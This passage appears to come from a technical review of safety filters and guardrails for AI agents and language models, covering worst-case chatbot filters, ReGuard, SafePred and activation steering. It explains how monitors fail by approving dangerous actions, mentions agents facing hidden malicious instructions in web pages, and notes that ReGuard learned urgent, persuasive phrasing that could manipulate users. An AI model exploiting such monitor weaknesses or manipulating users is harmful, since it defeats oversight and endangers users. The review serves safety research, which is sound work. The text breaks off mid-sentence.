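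Amodei and colleagues were most concerned that a system may fail without warning. Speech recognisers trained on clean recordings did badly on noisy ones, yet often assigned high confidence to their mistakes. A cleaning robot that had never seen a pet might try to wash one with soap. A safety check that relies on a trained model, such as a camera system that detects whether the road is clear, can also fail without warning.

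One way to estimate performance in new conditions is to give more weight to the training examples that resemble them. Suppose 10 of a self-driving car's 1,000 training images show wet roads, but half of the roads it now meets are wet. Each wet image then gets a weight of 50, and half of the estimate depends on those ten images. The method also assumes that the right answer for a given image is the same in both settings. Amodei and colleagues object that nobody can test this assumption without correct answers from the new setting.

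Other methods estimate the error rate directly from unlabelled data. For example, two obstacle detectors that are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently will agree 82% of the time, counting the cases where both are right and those where both are wrong. If their agreement falls to 68%, each is probably right only about 80% of the time. But if fog blinds both detectors at once, they may agree perfectly while both are wrong.

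Detecting unfamiliar conditions is useful only if the system then responds sensibly. It can ask a person if there is time, collect more information, for instance by testing the brakes lightly while the road ahead is empty, or fall back on a cautious policy. The 2016 paper suggested reachability analysis as a source of such policies, but reported no known work at the time that combined it with a way to detect unfamiliar conditions. Eight years later, Bajcsy and Fisac similarly argued that systems that interact with people must closely tie detection to a strategy for limiting the harm.

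If a car finds that ice has reduced its braking to 1 m/s² and it can see 50 metres ahead, the cautious policy is to stay at or below 10 m/s, the highest speed from which it can stop in that distance. It has to slow down before the traffic comes into view. If it discovers the ice at 20 m/s with 50 metres left, no cautious policy is available because it can't stop in time.

### Safe learning in 2025 and 2026

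Recent work tries to compute safe sets without a complete hand-written model. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025) builds one from recordings of how the system moved. The method starts with a set in which a controller can already keep the system, then repeatedly adds states from which the system can reach that set without failing. Other researchers train neural networks to approximate the safety value function instead of storing it in an enormous table. But a network's estimate of safety may be wrong in conditions its training didn't cover.

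Language models are also being used in control systems, but they are far too slow for split-second tasks such as braking. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) survey this work and recommend using the model as a supervisor. It would set goals and limits every few seconds or minutes, while a fast, proven controller kept the machine stable from one millisecond to the next. They treat the model's thinking time as a delay, a failed request as a lost signal, and a false but plausible answer as a disturbance.

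Treating a language model's errors as a disturbance lets engineers reuse established proofs, provided that the disturbance has a known bound. For a car's braking, tests on wet and dry roads can supply that bound. Du and Chan found that none of the existing surveys of driving, networks and other physical systems included a bound on the language model's errors with a stability proof built on it. They therefore present their own stability result as a template for designers, not a theorem. They also found that more capable models often came with weaker formal assurances.

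In a physical system, a filter can contain some of these errors whatever their cause. If the model sets a target speed of 30 m/s with traffic 50 metres ahead, the filter can block it, because the formula for stopping distance gives 90 metres at that speed. There is no such formula for an agent that sends emails or deletes files, so its safety filter has to estimate from examples which actions the system can recover from.

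## A guardrail that predicts harm and recovers from it

A conversation has no formula like the one for stopping distance, and the harm a chatbot causes often depends on what the user does with its answers. Bajcsy and Fisac give the example of a child who asks a chatbot for help preparing food. The chatbot tells the child to take a bowl. The child picks a metal one and puts it in the microwave, where it can spark and start a fire. The chatbot should have specified a microwave-safe bowl, but a filter that checks each message for harmful content would let "take a bowl" through because the text itself is harmless.

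Bajcsy and Fisac therefore treat the AI and its user as one system that changes over many steps. They also separate what people value from what they need. Values belong in the AI's objective, where it can trade one against another. Needs, such as avoiding injury or financial ruin, are constraints that must hold at all times, so the AI may not violate one to gain more of something people value.

### A game against the worst plausible user

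They describe the exchange as a game. The AI's *internal state* z is its current representation of the whole situation, such as the numbers a language model computes from the conversation so far. It changes with the AI's action a, the human's action h and anything else the AI observes, o:

z(t+1) = f(z(t), a(t), h(t), o(t))

The designers choose a set H(z) of human actions that the AI must account for in state z. The widest set contains every action a person could take. A narrower set might leave out reckless behaviour, such as microwaving a metal bowl after reading a warning against it.

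The *failure set* F contains the internal states in which the AI judges that a critical need may have been violated. These needs can come from explicit rules or common sense. A user may also mention a severe allergy, or the AI may infer a need from the user's behavior. Bajcsy and Fisac offer anecdotal evidence that models have some of this common sense. They gave GPT-4 a conversation in which an AI helps a user make popcorn while the user's parents are out, and GPT-4 responded that the bowl and plate might not be microwave-safe.

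Let ℓ(z) be a safety margin that is negative inside the failure set. The value of a state is then

V(z) = max over AI policies, min over allowed human behaviour, min over future times, of ℓ

This is the car's safety value function with the user as the disturbance. An imaginary opponent picks the allowed human behaviour that makes the margin smallest, so the AI plans for the most harmful thing the child might do, however unlikely, without assuming that the child wants a fire. Designers could approximate the solution by training two neural networks against each other, one as the AI and one as the user.

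### The filter and its theorem

An AI that always followed the safest policy would be of little use, so Bajcsy and Fisac use that policy only when needed. Their safety filter has three parts. The *fallback policy* π chooses actions only to avoid failure. The *monitor* Δ(z, a) checks whether the fallback could still prevent failure after the AI takes action a, and returns zero or a positive number if it could. The *intervention rule* φ(z, a) allows an action that passes this check and otherwise replaces it with one that does, such as the fallback's own action.

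The theorem concerns an AI that starts in a state where the fallback passes the check. Whatever actions its ordinary policy then proposes, and whatever the user does within the allowed range, the filtered system never enters the failure set. In symbols:

If Δ(z(0), π(z(0))) ≥ 0, and h(t) is in H(z(t)) for every t, then z(t) is not in F for any t ≥ 0

Here the filtered action φ(z(t), a(t)) replaces a(t) in the equation for the next state.

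Bajcsy and Fisac state the theorem without a proof, but it follows from definitions that Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, set out for robots. Call a state *recoverable* if the fallback, used from then on, would prevent failure against all allowed human behaviour. A recoverable state is never itself a failure, so it is enough to show that every state along the way is recoverable. The argument goes by induction, for a filter that switches to the fallback whenever an action fails the check:

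1. The starting state is recoverable, because the fallback passes the check there.
2. Suppose the state at step t is recoverable. If the proposed action passes the check, the next state is recoverable too, because that is what the check tests.
3. If the proposed action fails, the filter uses the fallback instead. The fallback was going to prevent failure from step t onwards, so it can still do so from step t+1.

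In both cases the next state is recoverable, and the same reasoning applies to the state after it. The filter only has to keep the fallback available and, as Hsu and colleagues point out, may never use it.

The proof also shows that if the monitor wrongly approves even one action, the system can end up in a state from which the fallback no longer works. If the monitor instead wrongly rejects a harmless action, the filter falls back unnecessarily and the user gets less help, but the system stays safe.

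In the kitchen, the fallback might be to tell the child to stop and wait for an adult. If the child reads every message before doing anything more, "take a bowl" passes the check, because the chatbot can still step in before the bowl reaches the microwave. "Put it in and press start" fails. If the child might keep going after the first message without reading the next one, the filter has to change the first message.

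### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem covers only failures that are represented in the AI's internal state. Bajcsy and Fisac's example is a chatbot that makes a subtly racist remark and doesn't detect the effect on the user. The remark harms the user, but the AI's state is outside its failure set, so the conversation still counts as safe under the theorem.

Robotics researchers have run into the same problem with newer filters that work on a *latent state*, a compressed representation that a neural network learns from camera images or other data. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) showed that these filters can produce unsafe behaviour when the latent state leaves out something the safety rule depends on.

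*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compared three latent states in a task where a pushed ball had to avoid the walls and a block. Safe and hazardous moves are hard to tell apart when they fall into the same small region of a latent state. Almost every safe move shared a region with a hazardous one in the state learned for planning, but fewer than half did in a state learned specifically for safety. When all three filters were set to miss the same share of hazards, the one using the safety-specific state refused about half as many safe moves as the others. A filter that uses a poor latent state therefore either misses more hazards or refuses more safe moves.

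The guarantee also holds only while the user's behaviour stays within the assumed range. Hsu and colleagues argue that guarantees of this kind cover only a specified class of failures under stated conditions, which engineers call the system's *operational design domain*, and they reject the common objection that such guarantees aim at absolute safety. These conditions are easier to state for a car, whose makers can specify roads and weather, than for a chatbot that anyone can use for any purpose.

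Finally, the monitor has to predict correctly. A monitor learned from data will sometimes be wrong, and Bajcsy and Fisac expect this to limit designers to statistical assurances for the foreseeable future. If a monitor wrongly approves 0.1% of dangerous actions and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of approving at least one in a thousand dangerous proposals. A service with millions of users may reach a thousand such proposals quickly.

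### Caution and usefulness

If the filter accounts for a wider range of human behaviour, the guarantee covers more cases but fewer actions pass, just as with wider limits on a car's disturbances. The table extends the bowl example to a child who may act on each message before reading the next.

| What the child might do | "Take a bowl" | "Take a microwave-safe bowl" | "Wait for an adult" |
|---|---|---|---|
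| Follow instructions, and recognise a microwave-safe bowl when asked for one | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Follow instructions, but mistake a metal bowl for a safe one | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Ignore instructions | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Under the second assumption, the chatbot can no longer help with the popcorn. Under the third, even the fallback fails, so the theorem's starting condition doesn't hold and the theorem guarantees nothing. Some limit on how people are assumed to behave is unavoidable, and somebody has to decide which people it fits.

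In the extreme case, a robot that assumes the worst of everyone around it may find no safe way to move. Roboticists call this the *freezing robot* problem. Hsu and colleagues recall early self-driving cars that failed to find a safe gap in moderately busy motorway traffic and took the exit instead.

Some of this loss is avoidable. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent learning with a perfect filter can, in the long run, perform as well as the best policy that never fails. A perfect filter changes an action only if that action would take the system out of the largest possible safe set, and it always substitutes a safe action. The agent can therefore do everything a safe agent could do, but nothing unsafe. The best score with the filter thus equals the best safe score, and an algorithm that would normally converge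 on the best policy will reach it.

In simulated robot tasks, Oh and colleagues' filtered agents had no safety violations during training and did at least as well as unfiltered ones. But the proof requires a perfect filter, a start inside the safe set and an environment whose rules don't change. The agent also has to train with the filter in place. Earlier studies had found that a policy that doesn't account for its filter may keep choosing unsafe actions, making the system swing back and forth between those actions and the filter's corrections. A language model trained without the filter could have the same problem.

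### When refusing is dangerous

A *guardrail* checks an AI model's inputs or outputs while the model is in use. Most guardrails for language models classify text and block whatever looks unsafe. Blocking works for a request for bomb-making instructions, since withholding an answer does no harm, but it works badly for an agent steering a car towards an obstacle, because the car keeps moving while the agent refuses to act.

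*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) introduces a guardrail that replaces an unsafe action with a recovery action. Bajcsy and Fisac jointly supervised the work, which is the most direct attempt so far to put their proposal into practice, although it leaves out the worst-case human opponent. The paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026.

Pandya and colleagues also trained the guardrail on outcomes measured over simulations longer than one step. Developers usually train guardrails on labels that mark text as acceptable or unacceptable, or on the result of a single simulated step. The outcome was measured by a safety margin ℓ, which in driving was the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and in shopping was the user's budget minus the total in the cart. The guardrail's only input is a text description of the situation.

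Let Q(z, a) be the guardrail's estimate of how safe action a is in state z. If the action leads to world state s′ and internal state z′, training pushes Q towards

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ)·ℓ(s′) + γ·min{ℓ(s′), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′)}

With γ = 1, the first term disappears, leaving the rule engineers use to compute a safe set. A learning algorithm that uses this rule can get stuck on a wrong estimate. Suppose a car can stay 10 metres from every obstacle forever, but the guardrail starts with an estimate of −100 everywhere. The rule takes the smaller of 10 and −100, so the estimate stays at −100 after every update.

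Pandya and colleagues used a *discount factor* γ of 0.99. The first update gives 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × (−100) = −98.9. Each further update removes 1% of the remaining error, so the estimate rises towards 10.

Discounting has a price, because distant failures count for less. Suppose the margin is 10 at every step until an unavoidable crash, and −1 from then on. With nine safe steps before the crash, the estimate is just below zero and the monitor objects. With ten, it is just above zero, and the monitor approves an action that leads to certain failure. At γ = 0.999 this would happen only from 96 safe steps on, but learning would be slower. (For driving, the researchers used a version of the equation that also takes account of reaching the end of the track, so these figures don't carry over to it.)

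ReGuard is a small open model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, trained with this equation. Training took 66 to 150 hours per task on one graphics card.

### Driving from a text description

In the driving simulation, a car moves at constant speed along a track with two round obstacles. The model receives the car's position, its heading and the distances to the obstacles and edges, and chooses whether to steer left, steer right or go straight. The car can't stop, so refusing to act is never a safe option. In the first test, each guardrail's recovery policy steered the whole way.

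| Guardrail | Reached the end safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with direct access to the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Trained to copy that guardrail's choices | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's judgements of each action | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.4% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.8% | 76.8% |
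| Qwen-2.5-72B | 22.3% | 72.5% |

The last five models had no training on the task, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so ReGuard's lead over them is weak evidence about current AI. The gap between 77.3% and 44.4% is more informative, because both of those guardrails were trained for this track. The first learned from real outcomes, and the second from a language model's opinion of whether an action looked safe. Their training algorithms also differed, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. But the second guardrail's short-sighted algorithm reached a success rate of 81.9% when it was given correct labels.

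ReGuard's monitor did less well than its steering. It agreed almost perfectly with the guardrail that had the exact state about whether any safe action remained, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 0.99 out of 1. It also approved 99% of the actions after which its own recovery policy succeeded, but it flagged only 56% of those after which recovery failed. The monitor overestimated its recovery policy, which is the error that breaks the theorem's proof. GPT-5 made the opposite error, flagging 92% of the actions that led to failure but approving only 2% of those that didn't.

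In a second test, Pandya and colleagues used ReGuard as a shield for three Llama models of different sizes. The models drove, and ReGuard took over only when its monitor predicted failure. The same guardrail, trained once, gave each model a higher success rate than any rival guardrail did. This supports the claim that developers can add such a guardrail to a model without access to its weights, though all three models came from the same family.

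The main comparison was with LlamaGuard, a widely used classifier that the researchers retrained for the track. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because it could respond to danger only by stopping, which ended the simulation before the crash. No more cars reached the end with LlamaGuard than with the models alone.

Adding a recovery policy to LlamaGuard hardly helped, even with the policy that had succeeded in 81.9% of runs by itself. LlamaGuard had learned to recognise actions that cause a crash at the next step, when it is usually too late to steer away. A guardrail has to learn detection and recovery together, because when it should raise an alarm depends on how much room the recovery needs.

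### Shopping and giving advice

In the shopping simulation, an agent has to get a cart below a $50 budget and can remove at most five items before checkout. Out of eight starting carts, ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven (87.5%), two of the untrained Llama models with five (62.5%), and a third with four (50%). ReGuard's lead of 25 percentage points over its base model is therefore a difference of only two carts.

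The task is also a weak test of recovery. In a real shop, an agent that can't meet the budget could safely refuse to buy anything. The margin also grows with every dollar removed, even if the user needed the item.

In the last simulation, ReGuard advised a driver instead of steering. Another language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, played the driver. It had no special instructions in one version, and in the other it took advice only if the advice sounded urgent and otherwise did something else.

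| Advice | Driver | Success without ReGuard | Success with ReGuard | Failure without | Failure with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At every step | Ordinary | 82.4% | 84.9% | 16.6% | 15.1% |
| At every step | Needs urgency | 42.9% | 53.3% | 56.7% | 46.5% |
| When the monitor objects | Ordinary | 44.9% | 64.2% | 54.7% | 25.4% |
| When the monitor objects | Needs urgency | 26.4% | 41.6% | 67.8% | 57.1% |

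In the first two rows, "without ReGuard" means that the advice came from the same small model before its safety training. In the other two, it means the driver had no adviser. ReGuard stepped in at 62% of steps for the ordinary driver and 72% for the other driver, so it intervened routinely rather than only in emergencies.

The researchers put the correct steering action in ReGuard's prompt, so these figures measure its ability to persuade, not to recognise danger. It learned to stress the danger and write the safe action in capitals for the driver who needed urgency. If the action in the prompt had been wrong, the same skill would have steered the driver into an obstacle. Bajcsy and Fisac had warned in 2024 that someone could misuse methods like theirs to build systems that manipulate users.

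### What the simulations leave untested

Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee for their guardrail, and they name two main limitations. Training needs a simulator that reliably labels outcomes as safe or unsafe, and many tasks don't have one. The guardrail also learns one fixed definition of safety, so a user with a different budget rule would need a new guardrail.

The simulations also avoid two of the theorem's three weak points. Failure is easy to define, since a car has either hit something or not. The text always contains the facts that matter, such as the distance to each obstacle, so the internal state omits nothing important, unlike in the chatbot example, where an insult went undetected. The driver is a language model with a fixed prompt, so no real person had to read advice while steering. Only the third weak point, a monitor that predicts wrongly, appeared in the results.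 The example of the child and the bowl, which would require simulating kitchens, microwaves and children, remains a thought experiment.

### Predicting consequences without a simulator

Developers can use a language model as a *world model* for an agent that works on a computer, predicting how the agent's surroundings will respond to its actions. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao et al., 2026) describes an agent that needs a newer version of the programming language Python for a project and changes the version the whole computer depends on. The change solves the immediate problem but can break other programs so badly that the user has to reinstall the system. A guardrail that checks only an action's immediate effects would probably approve it.

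SafePred uses a language model to predict the immediate and later effects of each action, compares them with a list of safety policies, and sends the agent a warning and a revised plan if it finds a violation. On a set of tasks where web pages contained hidden malicious instructions, it raised the share of runs that followed the policies from 54.8% to 97.6%, and the share of completed tasks from 63.1% to 97.6%. HarmonyGuard, which also gives the agent corrections but doesn't look ahead, reached 92.9% for following the policies and 76.2% for completing tasks.

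This is good evidence for correcting an agent rather than only refusing its actions, but weaker evidence for predicting long-term harm. Chen and colleagues classed the web attacks as short-term risks. On tasks with long-term risks, SafePred raised policy compliance to 100%, but the unguarded agent already complied 93.2% of the time, which left little to improve. Smaller models predicted less accurately because they often misclassified reasonable exploration as dangerous.

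In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined the predictions themselves. They compared agents with no predictor, agents that could consult one, and agents whose predictor could block an action and require a different action. The table gives scores out of 100 on office-style computer tasks for agents with no predictor and agents whose predictor could block actions.

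| Model | Safety, no predictor | Safety, blocking | Completion, no predictor | Completion, blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Blocking made all four models safer on these tasks but used 6.3 times as many tokens. On simulated household tasks, it raised the rate of confirmed safe success for only one of the four. Optional advice was less useful. It lowered the safety scores of two models on the office tasks, and the agents rarely asked for it on the household tasks.

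Zhao and colleagues also gave false predictions to the agent built on Qwen3.5-27B. Replacing the real explanations with irrelevant text raised its safety score by another 3.5 points but lowered completion by 10.5. Inverting the predictions raised safety to 90.1 and cut completion to 13.7. An agent that gets little done has few chances to break a rule, so a high safety score alone isn't evidence that a guardrail can predict harm. The predictors also tended to miss more risks beyond the next step, which are the ones an agent needs to be warned about in order to recover.

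In another test, the researchers replaced the predictions with actual results by first running each proposed action in an isolated copy of the environment. The safety score was 84.7, slightly below the 85.1 with ordinary predictions. An action's immediate result doesn't show whether the agent can still avoid harm afterwards, and the agent had no tested fallback to use if it couldn't.

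## Feedback controllers inside a language model

ReGuard and SafePred both work from outside the model. Other researchers put the controller inside the language model, where it changes the numbers the model computes before it outputs a word. A controller there can read the model's state exactly, without a camera or human rater, but it is much less certain what the numbers mean.

### Layers as time steps

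A language model represents each token of a text as a list of several thousand numbers, called *activations*. Each layer reads the lists and adds a correction to each one. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to predict the next token, appends that token to the text and starts again.

Rodríguez Abella and colleagues explain that this adding-on makes a layer look like one step in a computer simulation of a physical system. To simulate a cooling cup of coffee, a programmer takes the current rate of cooling, multiplies it by a short time step and adds the result to the temperature. Coffee at 80 °C that is losing 2 degrees a minute will be at 79 °C after a step of half a minute. A layer does much the same:

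new activations = old activations + small weight × (a function of the old activations)

The layer number is treated as time. This correspondence becomes exact only in the limit of very many layers that each make a very small change, so it is an approximation for a real model with a few dozen layers.

A controller can also treat each token the model writes as a time step. *Closing the Loop*, a paper on computer-generated music, uses one PID controller across the layers and another to adjust the strength of the correction from one generated step to the next. The controllers described below work across the layers.

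### Adding a direction

*Activation steering* changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Researchers usually start with two sets of prompts, such as toxic and harmless ones. They run both sets through the model, average each set's activations at each layer, and subtract the toxic average from the harmless one. The difference is a *steering vector*, which they add to the model's activations when it processes new text.

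If each activation were a list of only two numbers, averaging (1, 1) for toxic prompts and (4, 5) for harmless ones, the steering vector would be the difference, (3, 4). Its length is 5, so its direction is v = (0.6, 0.8). The *feature strength* of an activation is how far it extends along v. For (2, 1), this is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The toxic average has a strength of 1.4 and the harmless average 6.4.

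Adding the vector raises the strength by 5 whatever it was before, so a prompt already at 6.4 ends up at 11.4. The recipe also relies on the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions, and that the directions of unrelated concepts are nearly perpendicular. Where they aren't, a push along one direction also changes the strength of other concepts.

### PID steering

In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) showed that several popular steering methods amount to proportional control. The set point at each layer is the average activation for harmless prompts. The error is the gap between that average and the average for harmful prompts, and the correction is a multiple of the gap. Of these methods, Activation Addition computes the gaps once from the unsteered model, while Mean-AcT works through the layers in order and recomputes each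 gap after steering the layers before it.

Nguyen and colleagues derived an equation for how the average error passes from one layer to the next. Reduced to a single number, it is

e(k+1) = a·(e(k) − u(k)) + w

Here *a* is how strongly layer *k* passes on a small change, *u* is the correction, and *w* is a disturbance that arises because the layer affects individual prompts differently from the average. With a = 1, w = 1 and u = 0.5·e, this is the equation for the cold room, and the error settles at 2. Even if the controller cancels the whole error at every layer (u = e), the next layer introduces a new error of w.

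PID steering adds integral and derivative terms, which run over layers instead of time:

u(k) = K_p·e(k) + K_i·(e(0) + … + e(k−1)) + K_d·(e(k) − e(k−1))

According to the paper's theorems, proportional steering leaves an error whenever the disturbance settles at a nonzero value, and the integral term removes that error, except when the disturbance is in a direction that the layer doesn't transmit. A correction has to pass through the layer to take effect, so it can't cancel a disturbance in such a direction. The derivative term doesn't increase the first overshoot if the term is small and the error is falling steadily beforehand.

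Experiments tested this on a randomly initialised 150-layer network and on the trained model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Under proportional steering, the error levelled off above zero. Adding the integral term brought it close to zero after a large overshoot, and adding the derivative term reduced the overshoot.

However, the proof that the integral version is stable contains a sign error, and its condition, q + M·h < 1, does not guarantee stability. Here *q* limits how much error remains after the proportional correction, *M* limits how strongly a layer passes on changes, and *h* is the integral gain. Suppose each layer multiplies every change by *a* = −0.5, the proportional gain is 1, and the integral gain is 0.1. Then q = 0 and M·h = 0.05, which meets the condition, but the running total of the error grows by about 5% per layer. In one dimension, the condition is sufficient if *a* is positive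 and constant. Nguyen and colleagues also report that the layers they observed did not reverse the error along its main direction, so the mistake may matter little in practice.

They also reply to the objection that real layers are not linear. They argue that whatever the linear equation leaves out can be counted as part of *w*, and that the results hold as long as *w* stays bounded. But the part left out grows with the distance between the steered activations and their targets, so the argument partly assumes the good behaviour it is meant to prove.

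For the main safety test, the researchers used 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. They measured toxicity with a trained classifier and, separately, with a Llama model as a judge. The table gives the share of toxic continuations.

| Steered model | Measured by | Unsteered | Mean-AcT | PID steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Classifier | 4.17% | 0.68% | 0.51% |
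| Gemma2-2B | Llama judge | 13.42% | 3.23% | 2.90% |
| Llama3-8B | Classifier | 5.80% | 1.21% | 0.72% |
| Llama3-8B | Llama judge | 15.00% | 5.09% | 4.36% |

PID steering did best in every row, but proportional steering alone achieved most of the reduction, and the further gain from PID was no larger than the spread between runs. The size of the benefit also depends on the sensor, since toxicity fell about eightfold when measured by the classifier but only three- to fivefold when measured by the judge. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 53.1% to 51.3% for Gemma and from 65.3% to 64.5% for Llama.

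### Balancing error against effort

A more basic limitation of PID steering is that researchers compute its corrections in advance, from average errors over a set of prompts, so a new prompt gets the same corrections whatever its activations are. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) therefore call it, in effect, an open-loop method in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*.

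Their own method, A-LQR, measures the feature strength of the actual text at every layer. It adapts the *linear-quadratic regulator*, a classic controller that penalises both the error and the correction. In the simplest case, the state is off target by *x*, the controller adds *u*, and the cost is

(x + u)² + u²

The cost is lowest where its slope, 2(x + u) + 2u, is zero, which gives u = −x/2, so the controller halves the deviation. For x = 4, the cost is 16 with either no correction or a full correction, but 4 + 4 = 8 when the controller corrects half the deviation. A designer who cares more about accuracy can put a larger weight on the first term.

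With several layers, the controller must also account for how later layers will change any remaining error. Suppose two layers each double an initial deviation x, and the cost is the square of the final deviation plus the squares of both corrections. A controller that plans only one layer ahead adds −x at each layer, ending with a deviation of x and a total cost of 3x². The best plan adds −4x/3 at the first layer and −2x/3 at the second, ending with a deviation of 2x/3 and a total cost of about 2.67x². It corrects more at the first layer because the second would double any deviation left by the first. The regulator computes such plans by working backwards from the last layer.

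This calculation uses a table of how each layer responds to small changes, called the *Jacobian*, which in principle differs for every input. Recomputing it for each new token would be far too slow, so Skifstad and colleagues tested how much it varies. At each layer of Gemma-2-2B, they compared the dominant directions of 50 Jacobians, scoring their similarity from 0 to 1. For unrelated prompts, the similarity reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers and was lower in the middle. For prompts on a single topic, it was around 0.5 in the middle layers. Three other models showed similar patterns.

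Any smooth layer is nearly linear close to a given input. The linear approximations at different inputs have also been found to resemble one another, so developers can compute one set of gains in advance and reuse it. A similarity of 0.5 is only a rough match, so the method relies on feedback to correct for the difference.

The correction at each layer is

u = (β* − β)·K·v

where β is the measured feature strength, β* is the set point, and *K* is the precomputed gain. The designer sets β* to a chosen multiple λ of the steering vector's length. In the two-number example with λ = 1, the set point is 5 and the activation (2, 1) has a gap of 3. An activation that is already at 5 is left alone. But one at 6 has a negative gap, so the controller pushes it back towards the toxic side, because a quadratic cost penalises deviations in both directions.

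### The error bound

Skifstad and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the activations can stray from a reference path, which is the average path of the harmless prompts. In one dimension, the deviation δ obeys

|δ(k+1)| ≤ c·|δ(k)| + ε + (L/2)·δ(k)²

Here *c* is the fraction of a deviation that remains after one layer with the controller on, ε is the mismatch between the reference path and what the model would do, and *L* measures the layer's curvature. With c = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and L = 0.2, the bound for a small initial deviation settles at about 0.21. If the initial deviation is above roughly 4.8, the bound grows at every layer, so it provides no useful guarantee.

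The bound held at every layer in ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B, but the researchers estimated *L* from sampled runs, so an unusual prompt could exceed that estimate. The bound became looser with Japanese or adversarial prompts, while the tracking stayed stable. The proof also doesn't strictly cover the steering formula, because the theorem assumes a controller that responds to the whole deviation from the reference path, and the formula responds only to the part along the direction v.

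### Toxicity and truthfulness

The toxicity tests again used a classifier and prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. In the next table, the third column shows Nguyen and colleagues' method, and the fourth shows a PID controller that Skifstad and colleagues built to measure each new text as A-LQR does.

| Model | Unsteered | PID in advance | PID with live measurement | A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% | 0.86% | 0.80% | 0.18% |
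| Llama-3-8B | 5.14% | 0.70% | 0.66% | 0.12% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26% | 3.52% | 0.60% | 0.12% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72% | – | 0.28% | 0.22% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.64% | – | 2.32% | 1.12% |

On Qwen-2.5-14B, both controllers with live measurement worked but the corrections computed in advance did nothing, which is the best evidence in the paper that feedback itself helps. A-LQR's improvement was smallest on the largest model, at about fivefold. The steering vectors also worked on a second dataset of toxic comments, where Llama-3-8B's rate fell from 7.18% to 0.24%.

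A controller can also lower the toxicity score by making the model's output incoherent. In a separate test on highly toxic prompts, unsteered Llama-3-8B gave toxic continuations 39.7% of the time. With the set point at λ = 2, the live PID controller cut this to 0.3%, but the proportion of distinct words fell from 26% to under 4%, and the text became incoherent. A-LQR cut the toxic share to 3.7%, with 17% distinct words. With gentler set points, the PID controller did slightly better than A-LQR. Skifstad and colleagues suggest this is because A-LQR is designed to reach a set point with little disruption, not to minimise toxicity.

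The test for truthfulness was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score multiplies the proportion of truthful answers by the proportion of informative ones, so a model can't score well by saying nothing.

| Model | TruthfulQA, unsteered | TruthfulQA, A-LQR | MMLU, unsteered | MMLU, A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 48.6 | 67.8 | 51.9 | 48.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.2 | 63.6 | 64.7 | 65.0 |
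| Qwen-2.5-14B | 53.2 | 76.3 | 78.8 | 71.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 55.3 | 84.7 | 82.8 | 75.4 |

The gains are large, but the two Qwen models lost about seven points on MMLU. The researchers built the "truthful" direction from TruthfulQA's own multiple-choice answers, so the controller may have partly learned which answers are scored as true on this benchmark. They included MMLU to check for this, and the losses suggest that the concern is justified, because a model that had become more truthful in general should not score lower on an exam.

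*ODESteer* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a steering method based on differential equations and reports a 5.7% improvement on TruthfulQA over earlier methods. When Skifstad and colleagues ran it on Qwen-2.5-14B, it scored 71.6 on TruthfulQA, below A-LQR's 76.3, but it lost less general ability, scoring 78.1 on MMLU. Which method is better depends on how much general ability a developer will give up for truthful answers.

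### A barrier that acts through the first token

A barrier function avoids the two-sided push, because it intervenes only when the state gets close to a limit. Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, designed one for toxic text. A classifier scores the text so far together with the token the model is about to add. If the score is *c* and the highest acceptable score is γ, the barrier function is

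h = γ − c

and the text is acceptable while h is at least zero.

The controller has an unusual actuator, an extra token that the designer puts in front of the prompt. The controller can change this token's activations in any way as the computation passes through the layers. The model computes the other tokens' activations normally, but the changes still affect them because each layer has an *attention* mechanism that passes information between tokens. Silvestre and colleagues used only one token so that the rest of the model would stay as close as possible to the original.

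The controller's influence is indirect. It sets how fast the first token moves, the first token's position affects how fast the last token moves, and only the last token's position affects h. A driver is in a similar situation, since the pedals change the car's speed and the speed then changes the gap to the car in front. The ordinary barrier condition limits dh/dt, which the controller can't change directly. The researchers therefore define a second function,

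h₁ = dh/dt + α·h

and apply the condition to h₁, which the controller can influence at once. If h and h₁ both start at zero or above and the condition holds, h never becomes negative.

The proof has to show that moving the first token can always change the last token's course in the required direction. Silvestre and colleagues prove that, for any given state, this fails only for exceptional weights. Weights drawn at random from a continuous range have zero probability of being exceptional.

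The result depends on several assumptions:

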